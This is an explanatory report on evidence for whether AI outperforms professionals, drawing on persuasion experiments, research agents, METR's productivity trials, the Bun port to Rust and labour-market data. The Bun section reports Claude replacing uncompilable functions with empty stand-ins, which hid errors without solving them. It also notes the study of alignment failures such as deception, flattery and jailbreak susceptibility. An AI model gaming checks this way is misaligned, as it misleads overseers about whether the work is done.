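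| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent another eight hours reviewing their conversations and practising against the AI that had beaten them. The best of the 275 people in the first two experiments fell four points short of the AI's average.

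The AI's advantage came largely from how much it could write. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

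So the AI argued no better than a coached debater when both wrote at the same rate. A client who pays for persuasion by text would still be right to prefer the unrestricted AI, since nobody would limit its speed in practice. But the client might also care about accuracy, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

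In a fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, and others to one of 18 canvassers whose company had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

This is the basis for the claim that AI was more than three times as effective. The ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7-pence gap between AI and the canvassers is better established, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

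The strongest reason for caution is that the canvassers had to type, whereas they usually talk to people. The chat software also kept them from pasting prepared text or drafting a reply while they waited. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that this may have slowed the canvassers down, and that people may be more persuasive in speech or with an audience that already trusts them.

The effects also faded. In September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

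### AI research

Two studies from the summer of 2026 offer more direct evidence of how AI compares with researchers than the figures AI companies publish on how much of their own research AI does. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central question of a high-quality unpublished paper, so the agents could not find the answer online or remember it from training. The paper's own authors graded the result.

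The researchers did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, allowing six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the graders rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result.

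Two papers are a very small sample, and graders who have already answered a question may undervalue a different approach to it. The agents also had to match people who had chosen the question and succeeded well enough to write a paper about it. The study had no second human team, and another competent researcher given the same question and six days might have failed too. The study is therefore better evidence of which parts of research are hard for AI than of how AI compares with the median researcher.

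*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, studies ten ways a model can behave badly, such as deceiving users, flattering them or obeying prompts designed to get round its safety training. Automated researchers proposed training methods and data to reduce each fault without making the model much less capable, and benchmarks measured the results. For comparison, 28 experienced human researchers had up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same benchmarks. The best automated methods did better than the humans' methods.

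However, the two sides worked under different conditions. The people's methods were "one-shot", so they could not test an idea and use the score to improve it. The study also compared their methods with the best of the automated ones. Choosing the best of many attempts produces a lead even if the ideas are no better on average. For example, if the quality of ideas is normally distributed, the best of 20 will typically be almost two standard deviations above the average.

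The best automated methods also worked on a benchmark not used to develop them and on models up to 4.7 times larger, so their success was not just luck on one test. Starting the automated researchers from the human ideas did not improve their performance. When software can score every attempt, trying many ideas is a sensible way to work, and AI can do it more cheaply than people. The study supports the claim that AI can find higher-scoring methods than experienced researchers who have one working day. It doesn't show what those researchers would achieve with a month and the chance to run their own experiments.

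The result applies to faults that benchmarks can already measure, as the word "well-characterized" in the title indicates. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI safety research also includes vaguer tasks that are hard to supervise, in which people and AI systems could both overlook the same serious mistake, and no leaderboard would reveal it.

### Text, scoring and working conditions

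The tests in these four fields differed in how much of the normal work they left out and how far participants could work as they usually do.

| Field | What the text format left out | How people's conditions differed from normal |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | seeing, hearing and examining the patient | no reference works or colleagues in Microsoft's test; another doctor's patients in the emergency study |
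| Forecasting | very little | on ForecastBench, mostly solitary work with little updating |
| Persuasion | voice, face and any existing relationship | typed messages to strangers, with no prepared text |
| AI research | very little | one attempt and at most eight hours in Anthropic's study |

AI did best when the necessary information was already written down or quick to find, and when producing a lot of output helped. This fits the persuasion results, the diagnoses from written cases and the search for training methods. But the text format cannot fully explain AI's successes. AI research is already done on computers, so Kirgis and colleagues had to remove little of the real work to test agents on it, and the agents still failed. The main difference from the task in Anthropic's study was that these agents had no benchmark to measure their progress toward an answer.

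In medicine, AI's lead over doctors was smaller in the studies that were closer to real practice. It was largest in Microsoft's simulation, smaller with emergency records and absent in the clinic. Better conditions for the doctors may explain part of this difference, but the studies also used different AI systems and cases of different difficulty. In persuasion, good conditions for the humans didn't remove AI's lead, since the AI won even though the debaters had money, preparation and coaching.

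The skill of the people AI is compared with also matters. Superforecasters and world-champion debaters are far better than the median person in their fields, so even a tie with them implies that AI is ahead of most practitioners on the same task. The evidence from forecasting and written persuasion is therefore stronger than the size of AI's lead suggests. The doctors in Microsoft's study were experienced generalists who weren't allowed to look anything up, so AI's much larger lead over them is weaker evidence about doctors in practice.

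## Productivity: personal reports and the trials that check them

Professionals who use AI usually work with it rather than compete against it, and many say it has made them several times as productive. Some of these reports are easier to check than others. Personal impressions depend on memory and guesswork. Outsiders can inspect a finished piece of software, but they can't check how long it would have taken without AI. Company statistics come from detailed records that outsiders can rarely see.

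### How much faster people feel

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers about their AI tools. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in the value of their work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question.

Speed and value can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. Suppose AI lets a researcher build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week. If the project hardly needs a dashboard, she has worked much faster but gained very little. METR considers value the more useful measure, although it is harder for people to judge. Two of METR's questions should have produced roughly matching answers but did not.

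METR finds averages this high plausible but has reasons to doubt them. Its own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of its earlier evidence that people overestimate how much AI helps them. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public results of the work for only two, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so participants may have been unusually interested in AI.

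The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. That is consistent with a large benefit, but METR treats it as weak evidence, partly because employers receive most of the value of faster work.

### Half a million lines of code in 11 days

Bun is a set of tools for running and testing JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Sumner (2026), describes using Claude to port it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents several common kinds of memory error. The original had 535,496 lines of code, excluding comments, and the port took 11 days in May 2026.

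Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then tried the method on three files. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each file, one copy wrote the translation, two others looked for faults, and a fourth fixed them. The copies then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and the failures in Bun's test suite, which makes more than a million checks. Sumner merged the new code when every test passed on all six platforms.

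Sumner was busy for most of the 11 days. Early on, the copies of Claude kept interfering with one another's files. Later, when functions would not compile, Claude began replacing them with empty stand-ins, which removed the error messages without solving the problem. Sumner noticed each time and changed the instructions.

Parts of Sumner's account are easy to check. He lists the kinds of mistake behind the 19 known faults that the port introduced, all since fixed. Willison (2026) found the number of an unreleased Bun version in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's statement that Anthropic was already shipping the port. Sumner also discloses that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that he used a pre-release version of Fable 5 for much of the work.

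How long the port would have taken by hand is much less certain. Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed about a year. That is roughly 750 working days, so his 11 days would be an almost seventyfold saving in human time. The saving in money is smaller, because the computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year, the human version would have cost $750,000, a little over four times as much as the AI version including Sumner's time.

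But Sumner also says he would never have spent a year of engineers' time on the port. The realistic alternative was to keep fixing bugs one at a time. METR's distinction between speed and value therefore applies here too, because the port may be worth much less to Bun than three years of engineers' pay.

The job suited AI unusually well. The old program defined exactly what the new one had to do, and the tests could check nearly all of it automatically. Most engineering projects start with a much less exact specification and less thorough tests. The project is also a single success, and Sumner didn't expect it to work at first. An engineer whose week-long experiment fails has little reason to write about it, so published cases can show what is possible but not how often such attempts succeed.

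### Figures from inside Anthropic

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September it added that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, although people still supervise this work. Both figures come from Anthropic's own records, and the second relies on ratings by its own models.

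The 80% figure counts only code that Anthropic accepted, so it leaves out failures. It is also little evidence of productivity. A team that used to merge 100 lines a day would reach 80% if its engineers still wrote 100 lines and Claude added 400. It would also reach 80% if it still merged 100 lines in total, with Claude writing 80 of them while the engineers spent their day instructing and correcting it. The team may have gained a great deal in the first case and nothing in the second. Even when AI increases the amount of code, that doesn't necessarily mean more products. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* describes a Harvard study in which developers produced 30% more code with AI but no significant increase in finished software.

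METR spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, examining internal data at Anthropic and conducting about 15 staff interviews. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the company's most capable internal model considered themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier for Mythos 5. These estimates came largely from informal polls on Slack. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered them very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and an individual's gain is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

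METR's own estimate is much lower. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's finding that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

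The two numbers could both be right. Suppose that AI makes people 12 times as fast at a share f of the work and does nothing for the rest, such as waiting for a model to finish training. The work as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/12),

which equals 2 when f is about 0.55. A twelvefold gain on just over half the work would therefore only double the overall pace. But the employees may also simply have overestimated their gains, and the Slack polls can't distinguish between these explanations.

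The doubling itself is uncertain. The benchmark index consists of easily verified tasks, so it may overstate the improvement in other work. The earlier rate may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with wide uncertainty, and is confident that the acceleration was not caused by faster growth in training compute.

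Readers also have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic could remove confidential material from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR's staff disagreed about parts of the assessment, and that METR takes no payment for its evaluations but AI companies give it access to their models.

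Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, and only slightly by working on its own. The doubling is therefore evidence about researchers using AI.

### Three tasks from one researcher's job

Few people who report large gains describe what AI could not do for them. Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho does so in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, 2026). In February 2026 he chose three tasks that he or his colleagues had already done, spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI to do each one, and counted a result as a success only if he would have used it. He then forecast when AI would succeed on the first attempt.

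| Task | What AI produced | Chance of success by the end of 2026 | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | A working site with wrong predictions and missing features | 10% | late 2027 |
| Write an article about the results of a survey | A readable draft with too many small faults to be worth fixing | 5% | late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | Part of the article on one site, with invented footnotes | 10% | mid-2028 |

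The website was the hardest of the three for a person. The economic model behind it has more than 40 parameters, and Ho guessed that someone familiar with the research paper would need several days. Claude Code quickly built a site that looked convincing, but its forecasts of economic growth were far from the real model's.

For the article, Ho gave Claude Opus 4.5 the survey data and Epoch's earlier posts as examples of style. Its first draft had no graphs, left out some of the survey's questions, and explained the forecasters' mistakes with claims the data didn't support. Since Ho's colleagues normally comment on his drafts, he gave the model two rounds of feedback with about 40 comments in total. The next versions had graphs and links but also new errors, and he decided it would be easier to start again.

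Moving an article between websites is dull work that takes Ho about two hours. Claude's browser extension could not copy the whole text at once, so it read the text one screenshot at a time. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, copied the main text but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled version to more than 10,000 subscribers.

Ho finds writing the article much easier than building the website, but he expects AI to master the writing later. Developers can test whether code works and train models on the result, but good writing is hard to score. AI companies also have more to gain from automating programmers, who are more numerous and better paid than writers.

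Ho alone judged the results, on three tasks he chose because he expected them to be difficult. He knew the work came from AI, and a determined expert could probably have got more out of the same models. But Ho wanted to see what he would get in an ordinary working day, and an hour of effort is about right for that. His test is also stricter than many benchmarks in a way that matters to employers, because somebody had to be willing to publish the result.

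The models Ho used are now old, but the newer systems that Epoch tried on its staff's work in November 2026 also fell short of its standard for employees. That fits his caution but doesn't show whether his forecasts are right, because they concern three particular tasks. He also thinks he would keep his job even if AI succeeded at all three, because he would move on to whatever it still did badly. For example, if AI could write better questions for Epoch's podcast, the hard part would become asking a good follow-up during the conversation.

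### Developers who felt faster and were slower

Ho could see directly that the work was unusable. People find it much harder to judge how long a task would have taken without AI, because they only did it with AI. A randomised trial provides the missing comparison by randomly assigning which tasks people do with AI and which they do without it.

METR ran such a trial between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced developers of open-source software. They worked on large projects that they had known for five years on average. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast: AI Coding Tools Can Actually Reduce Productivity* sets out the procedure:

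1. Each developer chose tasks from their own to-do list and split large ones into pieces of an hour or two. This produced 246 tasks.
2. The developer estimated how long each task would take with and without AI.
3. Chance then determined whether the developer could use AI tools on the task.
4. The developer did the work while recording the screen, and reported the time it took.
5. METR compared the actual times with the estimates. Since the developers had made their estimates before they knew whether they could use AI, the estimates corrected for some tasks being longer than others.

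When developers could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Economists had predicted 39% less time and machine-learning experts 38% less, according to the study's summary, reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

After the trial, the developers still thought that AI had saved them 20% of their time. At the measured slowdown, a task that needs 60 minutes by hand would take about 71 minutes with AI, but a developer who believed in a 20% saving would think that it needed about 89 minutes without AI. That estimate is wrong by about 29 minutes, while the slowdown is only about 11 minutes.

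Both the developers and the researchers knew when AI was being used, because there is no placebo version of a coding assistant. METR examined 20 features of the study that might have caused the slowdown and found that the result held up across its analyses, but it could not rule out every effect of the experimental setup. The trial also does not explain the gap between how fast the developers felt they were working and their measured speed. Nate Rush, a co-author, said so in Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* and noted that the study measured only time, which is one part of productivity.

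The trial had only 16 participants, so the slowdown is evidence only about skilled developers using early-2025 tools on code they knew very well. A newcomer to the same projects might have gained from AI even then. The trial also gives reason to doubt self-reports. In METR's 2026 survey, people looking back at March 2025 put the gain in value from AI at 1.3 times. They were different people doing different work, so they may have been right, but METR's developers were working during the same period and were sure that AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

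### Why the follow-up trial is hard to read

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and a larger group. Ten of the original developers came back and 47 new ones joined, working on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. METR (2026) reports that tasks took less time with AI for both returning and new developers.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
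| Original trial, 16 developers | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both later intervals include zero, so on these data alone AI may have had no effect. But the intervals for the original and returning developers overlap only between 2% and 9% more time, which suggests that AI was helping the returning developers more than before.

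METR does not trust the size of either estimate, mainly because some developers stayed out of the trial and others withheld tasks from it. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. One said it would be like "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined told METR they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that took two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

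Suppose, for example, a developer has ten tasks of 100 minutes each, and AI halves the time on four of them and makes no difference to the other six. AI then saves 200 of 1,000 minutes, or 20%. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the trial includes only seven tasks and measures a saving of 50 minutes out of 700, or about 7%.

METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made them less willing to do tasks they disliked. Some were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Time also became harder to measure, because a developer can start an AI agent on one task and work on something else while it runs. Some developers reported that the quality of the finished code differed with and without AI, or that they wrote more documentation and tests in one case than the other, so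 the times being compared were not always for the same amount of work.

METR thinks its figures are probably a lower bound on the true benefit, because some people and tasks are missing from the trial. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed up developers materially, but this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) looks for signs of the missing benefit in the data METR collected. The overall saving was about 6%, and the paper's estimates for different tasks and developers range from 5% to 25%. Combining the adjustments for tasks and developers gives about 20%. The author chose values that lean towards large savings to see how much selection could matter, and does not offer 20% as a best guess. Reanalysis also cannot recover tasks that developers never submitted.

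METR has proposed several new designs, each with a drawback. Shorter, more intensive experiments with better pay might persuade enthusiasts to work without AI for a few days, but would cost more. Giving all developers the same fixed tasks would stop them from withholding tasks, but the tasks would no longer come from their own projects. Assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI would also remove the choice of tasks, but the people who most dislike working without AI would be even more likely to refuse. METR has also turned to other methods, including its survey and the investigation at Anthropic, but neither of these has a randomly chosen group that works without AI.

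The refusals are some evidence that AI is useful, since people don't usually turn down paid work to keep a tool they find useless. But the developers in the first trial liked AI while it was slowing them down. Refusing to work without a tool also doesn't show that the tool outperforms its user, since an accountant might refuse to work without a spreadsheet.

### From help to comparison

All these trials measure uplift, the change in a person's output or speed when AI is available. To find out whether AI outperforms a competent human, researchers would have to compare AI working alone with a person working alone, and that comparison can give the opposite answer.

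Suppose that a task takes a developer 100 minutes by hand. Instructing the AI and checking its work takes c minutes, and its work is usable with probability q. If the developer does the task by hand whenever the AI fails, the average time with AI is

c + 100(1 − q) minutes.

A developer who needs 100 minutes to do a task by hand can save time with an AI system that succeeds on only 40% of tasks. If instructing the system and checking its work takes 30 minutes, and the developer redoes the failed tasks by hand, the average is 90 minutes per task, 10% less than without AI. A system that always succeeds can still slow the developer down. If the developer spends 119 minutes instructing it and reading every line, each task takes 19% longer than it would by hand.

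The trial by Goh and colleagues makes the second case more plausible. Access to GPT-4 barely improved doctors' scores on diagnostic cases, although GPT-4 alone scored well above them. The trial could show this only because it also tested the model by itself, which METR's trials did not do.

Large gains are just as ambiguous. Sumner's port took a small fraction of the time he thinks engineers would have needed, but he noticed the empty functions and stopped the copies of Claude from interfering with one another. Without him, Claude might have delivered a program that compiled but did very little.

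It also matters who receives the help. In a randomised biology trial by Hong and colleagues, 153 novices attempted laboratory procedures, some with language models from mid-2025 and others with only the internet. The group with AI was not significantly more likely to complete the whole set of procedures. No trained biologists took part, so even a large benefit would have shown only that AI can bring beginners closer to their level. Much of the difficulty also lay in handling cells and equipment, which the claim about cognitive tasks doesn't cover.

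Uplift can still be indirect evidence. If the tools of early 2025 had been able to do METR's tasks quickly and to the projects' standards, experienced developers would probably have found a way to save time with them. The slowdown therefore makes it less likely that those tools outperformed the developers at that work. The less a person has to do, the closer a productivity gain comes to a test of AI alone. A port that needed three hours of planning and no further attention would be much stronger evidence than one that needed a skilled engineer for most of 11 days. Reports of productivity gains seldom include the hours people spent instructing, checking and repairing the AI's work, so readers usually can't tell which of these two cases a given project resembles.

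## What firms and labour markets show

Sceptics look at what employers do because a firm's costs include the time spent checking and repairing AI's work, which most personal reports leave out. They argue that if AI were both better and far cheaper than competent professionals, employers would already be replacing those professionals on a large scale. Since employers aren't doing so, the sceptics conclude that AI can't be both.

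The argument also assumes that firms would recognise the advantage and act on it within a few years, and it depends on accurate facts about replacement. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, Amazon, Salesforce, Allianz and HP have all cited AI as a reason for recent job cuts, and JPMorgan Chase says that AI has let it reduce staffing in some departments by 30% to 40%. Such statements are weak evidence that AI caused the cuts, because a company that has to cut costs may prefer to credit new technology. Broader data on output, hiring and freelance work are more useful.

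### More code and a little more software

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity in merged pull requests, sets of code changes that a developer submits and the company accepts. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

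AI probably caused only part of the increase. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. The gain was about 12% at first and grew as developers used the tools more. Two other methods gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither of which was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time. But they regard their own estimates as an upper bound rather than an industry average, because the company put no limit on AI use and had many new projects.

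The extra work seems to have been real. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and bug fixes and new features increased faster than pull requests overall. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise. However, the number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only 50%, so the company handed much of the checking to AI.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
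|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The merge rate fell only slightly, but more lenient checks could also have kept it high. Reversals are a better sign of quality, though they miss faults that nobody notices for months.

The number of people submitting code at the company must also have grown by nearly half, because total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while output per developer grew 2.09-fold. Some of the additional people were probably managers who had written little code before, and the company may have been expanding anyway. The price of AI can hardly have stopped it from replacing engineers, since by April 2026 it was spending $856 per developer per month on Claude Code, a small fraction of an engineer's salary.

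Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a large gap between code and finished products. They followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been about as active in the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete to agents that work alone. The cumulative effects of adopting all of them were:

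- about 17 times as many lines of code
- 180% more commits (saved sets of changes)
- 50% more projects
- 30% more software releases

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by "weak links". A release needs people to review the code and decide what to ship, so faster writing helps only until those people are fully occupied. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next. A value this far below 1 means that more of one can do little to make up for a shortage of the other. If A is the AI's output, H is the human effort and, for simplicity, both count equally, then

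output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

When A and H are both 1, output is 1. Doubling A, the supply of code, raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%.

A 30% rise in releases is therefore compatible with AI that writes code better than any professional. It is harder to reconcile with AI that also reviews, tests and ships software as well as professionals do, because firms could use such AI to remove the bottleneck.

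The extra software has also had few users. Since mid-2025 the number of new apps has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and more slowly on Google Play. Demirer and colleagues examined four marketplaces and found that total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them, and the data can't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies build for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

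### Profits and hiring

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). About a third said their organisation had built software with AI coding agents instead of buying it. Eight in ten said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier.

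Profit is an imperfect test of what AI can do. The survey answers are respondents' own judgments, and competition can make firms pass savings on to customers as lower prices, leaving profits unchanged. But a large cost advantage should at first raise the profits of firms that adopt AI early. The freelance marketplace Upwork (2026) quotes one of its advisers, the economist Nick Bloom, as saying that in another survey, of nearly 6,000 executives, most firms had seen little measurable impact from AI.

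Job cuts have also fallen short of expectations. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year. A year later, only about half that share said it had.

Firms can also replace people without dismissing them. Economists at Anthropic interviewed staff at 58 American firms, all Anthropic customers, and Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026) summarises the findings. Only two firms had completely eliminated a job and dismissed someone because of automation. But two thirds were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI, mostly by not filling posts they would otherwise have needed as they grew. Nine had cut contractors, and one financial company had let go of well over 100 data processors and developers abroad. The sample is not representative, and managers can only guess how many people they would have hired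 without AI. Even so, counting only layoffs would miss most of these reductions.

A hiring slowdown should affect young people first, since many are looking for their first job. Economists at Stanford have found that young workers in jobs highly exposed to AI have fallen behind their peers in employment. Remote work could also explain this gap, because people can do many of these jobs from home and employers may be reluctant to train beginners remotely. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing exposed jobs done in an office with remote jobs that AI hardly affects. Even if AI caused the whole gap, that would show only that firms prefer AI to beginners, who are usually less skilled than the median professional.

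### Freelance work

Freelance markets can react faster than employers because a client who no longer needs a copywriter can just not post the job, without having to dismiss an employee or reorganise a team.

In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork through 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. They used each person's profile and hourly rate to predict how many contracts they would win, then measured how much each kind of information contributed to the prediction. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, signs of skill such as education, experience and past reviews became about 7.8% less important in the work most exposed to AI, compared with work not exposed to it. Price became about 1.1% more important, and demand moved towards cheaper freelancers.

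Siddiq and Zhang suggest that clients pay a smaller premium for skill because they expect AI to even out the quality of freelancers' work. If so, AI can supply some of what a skilled writer adds. But the change is modest, and it reflects the work of people who may be using AI, not the work of AI alone. The study also leaves out freelancers who closed their accounts before March 2026, and they may have lost the most work.

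The number of small jobs has fallen much more. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) cites earlier research in which demand for skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20% to 50%. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that Upwork's managers told investors AI was reducing business on contracts of $500 or less. It also cites an outside firm's count, which found 32% fewer writing projects and 20% fewer translation projects on Upwork in 2025. Entry-level projects fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, but the whole market fell by 19.1%, so some of the decline may not be due to AI.

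Larger jobs have held up better. In Poland, Rzeczpospolita's *AI przejmuje proste zlecenia. Freelancer częściej zarabia na wideo i programowaniu* reports that copywriting contracts on the platform Useme fell by 12% over a year, while the median value of a copywriting job rose by 22%. Such averages can mislead, because they rise when the cheapest jobs disappear, even if the remaining jobs pay no more. On Fiverr, another platform, IT Business Net's *The Future Of Work And The Laptop Lifestyle* (2026) cites a 12.9% rise in spending per buyer, to $373, as a sign that the money hasn't vanished. But the number of buyers fell from 3.3 million to 2.4 million, so total spending must have dropped by about 18%.

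Some former clients now do the work themselves. PYMNTS's *Digital Freelancers Find More Work and New Pressure on Pay* (2026) reports a survey of American consumers. Of those who needed digital or creative work, 57.5% had used AI to do it and 19.1% had paid someone. Many of those who used AI might never have hired anyone. In the same survey, according to PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index*, 45% of digital freelancers had more work than a year earlier and 15% had less. More than a third had been asked to fix or finish AI's work. The survey included only 144 digital freelancers and left out people who had given up freelancing more than a year before.

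*Work at the Frontier*, a report OpenAI produced with Upwork in November 2026, finds that AI-related freelance projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Both companies have an interest in this conclusion, since OpenAI sells AI and Upwork earns money when clients hire people to use it. The data also cover only projects for which clients wanted a freelancer, so they would miss any job that AI did well enough for the client not to need one.

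### Why replacement might be slow

Someone who believes that AI already does individual tasks better than people can argue that other obstacles delay replacement. This explanation is most convincing when it predicts where replacement should happen first and the data match the prediction. If it would fit any pattern of replacement, it only keeps the claim from being disproved.

If slow adoption explains why AI's effect is still small, firms built around AI should already need far fewer people. Six start-ups in Anthropic's interviews estimated that without AI they would employ four times as many people on average. In older firms, automation often stalls because it depends on experts who don't want to build their own replacements. McKinsey's figures fit this explanation less well. The share of organisations that were scaling up AI across the business, or had already done so, rose from 38% to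 44% in a year, but the share reporting higher profits stayed the same. Slow adoption can explain a small effect, but it becomes a less convincing explanation the longer firms use AI widely without a gain in profit.

If liability is what stops AI from replacing people, it should replace them fastest where mistakes do the least harm. Small contracts did shrink most, but they are often the easiest jobs too, so we can't tell whether liability or difficulty matters more. Upwork's *AI Trends on the World’s Work Marketplace* reports that 66% of clients highly trust the work of freelancers who use AI, while 26% trust work by AI alone. Clients may want a person they can hold responsible, or they may have seen AI make mistakes. Until someone separates these reasons, liability is a poorly supported explanation for why clients would still hire people if AI outperforms them.

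The evidence for a review bottleneck is more direct, because He and colleagues measured the growing load on reviewers. They also found that AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to final decision than pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month. Professionals' code needs review too, so only the extra checking counts against AI.

Missing context should matter most in old, complicated projects. At the company in He and colleagues' study, AI adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by about 12% in older ones, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, which may explain part of the difference. The cuts to contractors also fit the missing-context explanation, because firms had already described those tasks precisely enough to outsource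 them.

Because jobs bundle many tasks, firms can similarly be expected to stop buying separate tasks before they eliminate whole jobs. In Anthropic's interviews, nine firms had cut contractors and only two had eliminated a job. Jobs can also change to absorb the time AI saves. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) describes people using AI for tasks outside their occupation, which could broaden their jobs even if their titles stay the same.

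Missing context and the bundling of tasks into jobs therefore explain much of the pattern. But these explanations also support much of the sceptic's case, because a competent employee knows the firm's unwritten rules and does all of the job's tasks.

### Which readings the market can test

Market data tell us little about Reading 1, the claim about many short, well-specified tasks, because employers seldom buy such tasks one at a time. Small freelance contracts are the best market test of Reading 2, the claim about most of the separate tasks in many desk jobs. The decline in these contracts for writing and translation supports Reading 2 in those two fields. But falling demand doesn't prove that AI matches the median professional, because a client may choose AI for being good enough and almost free.

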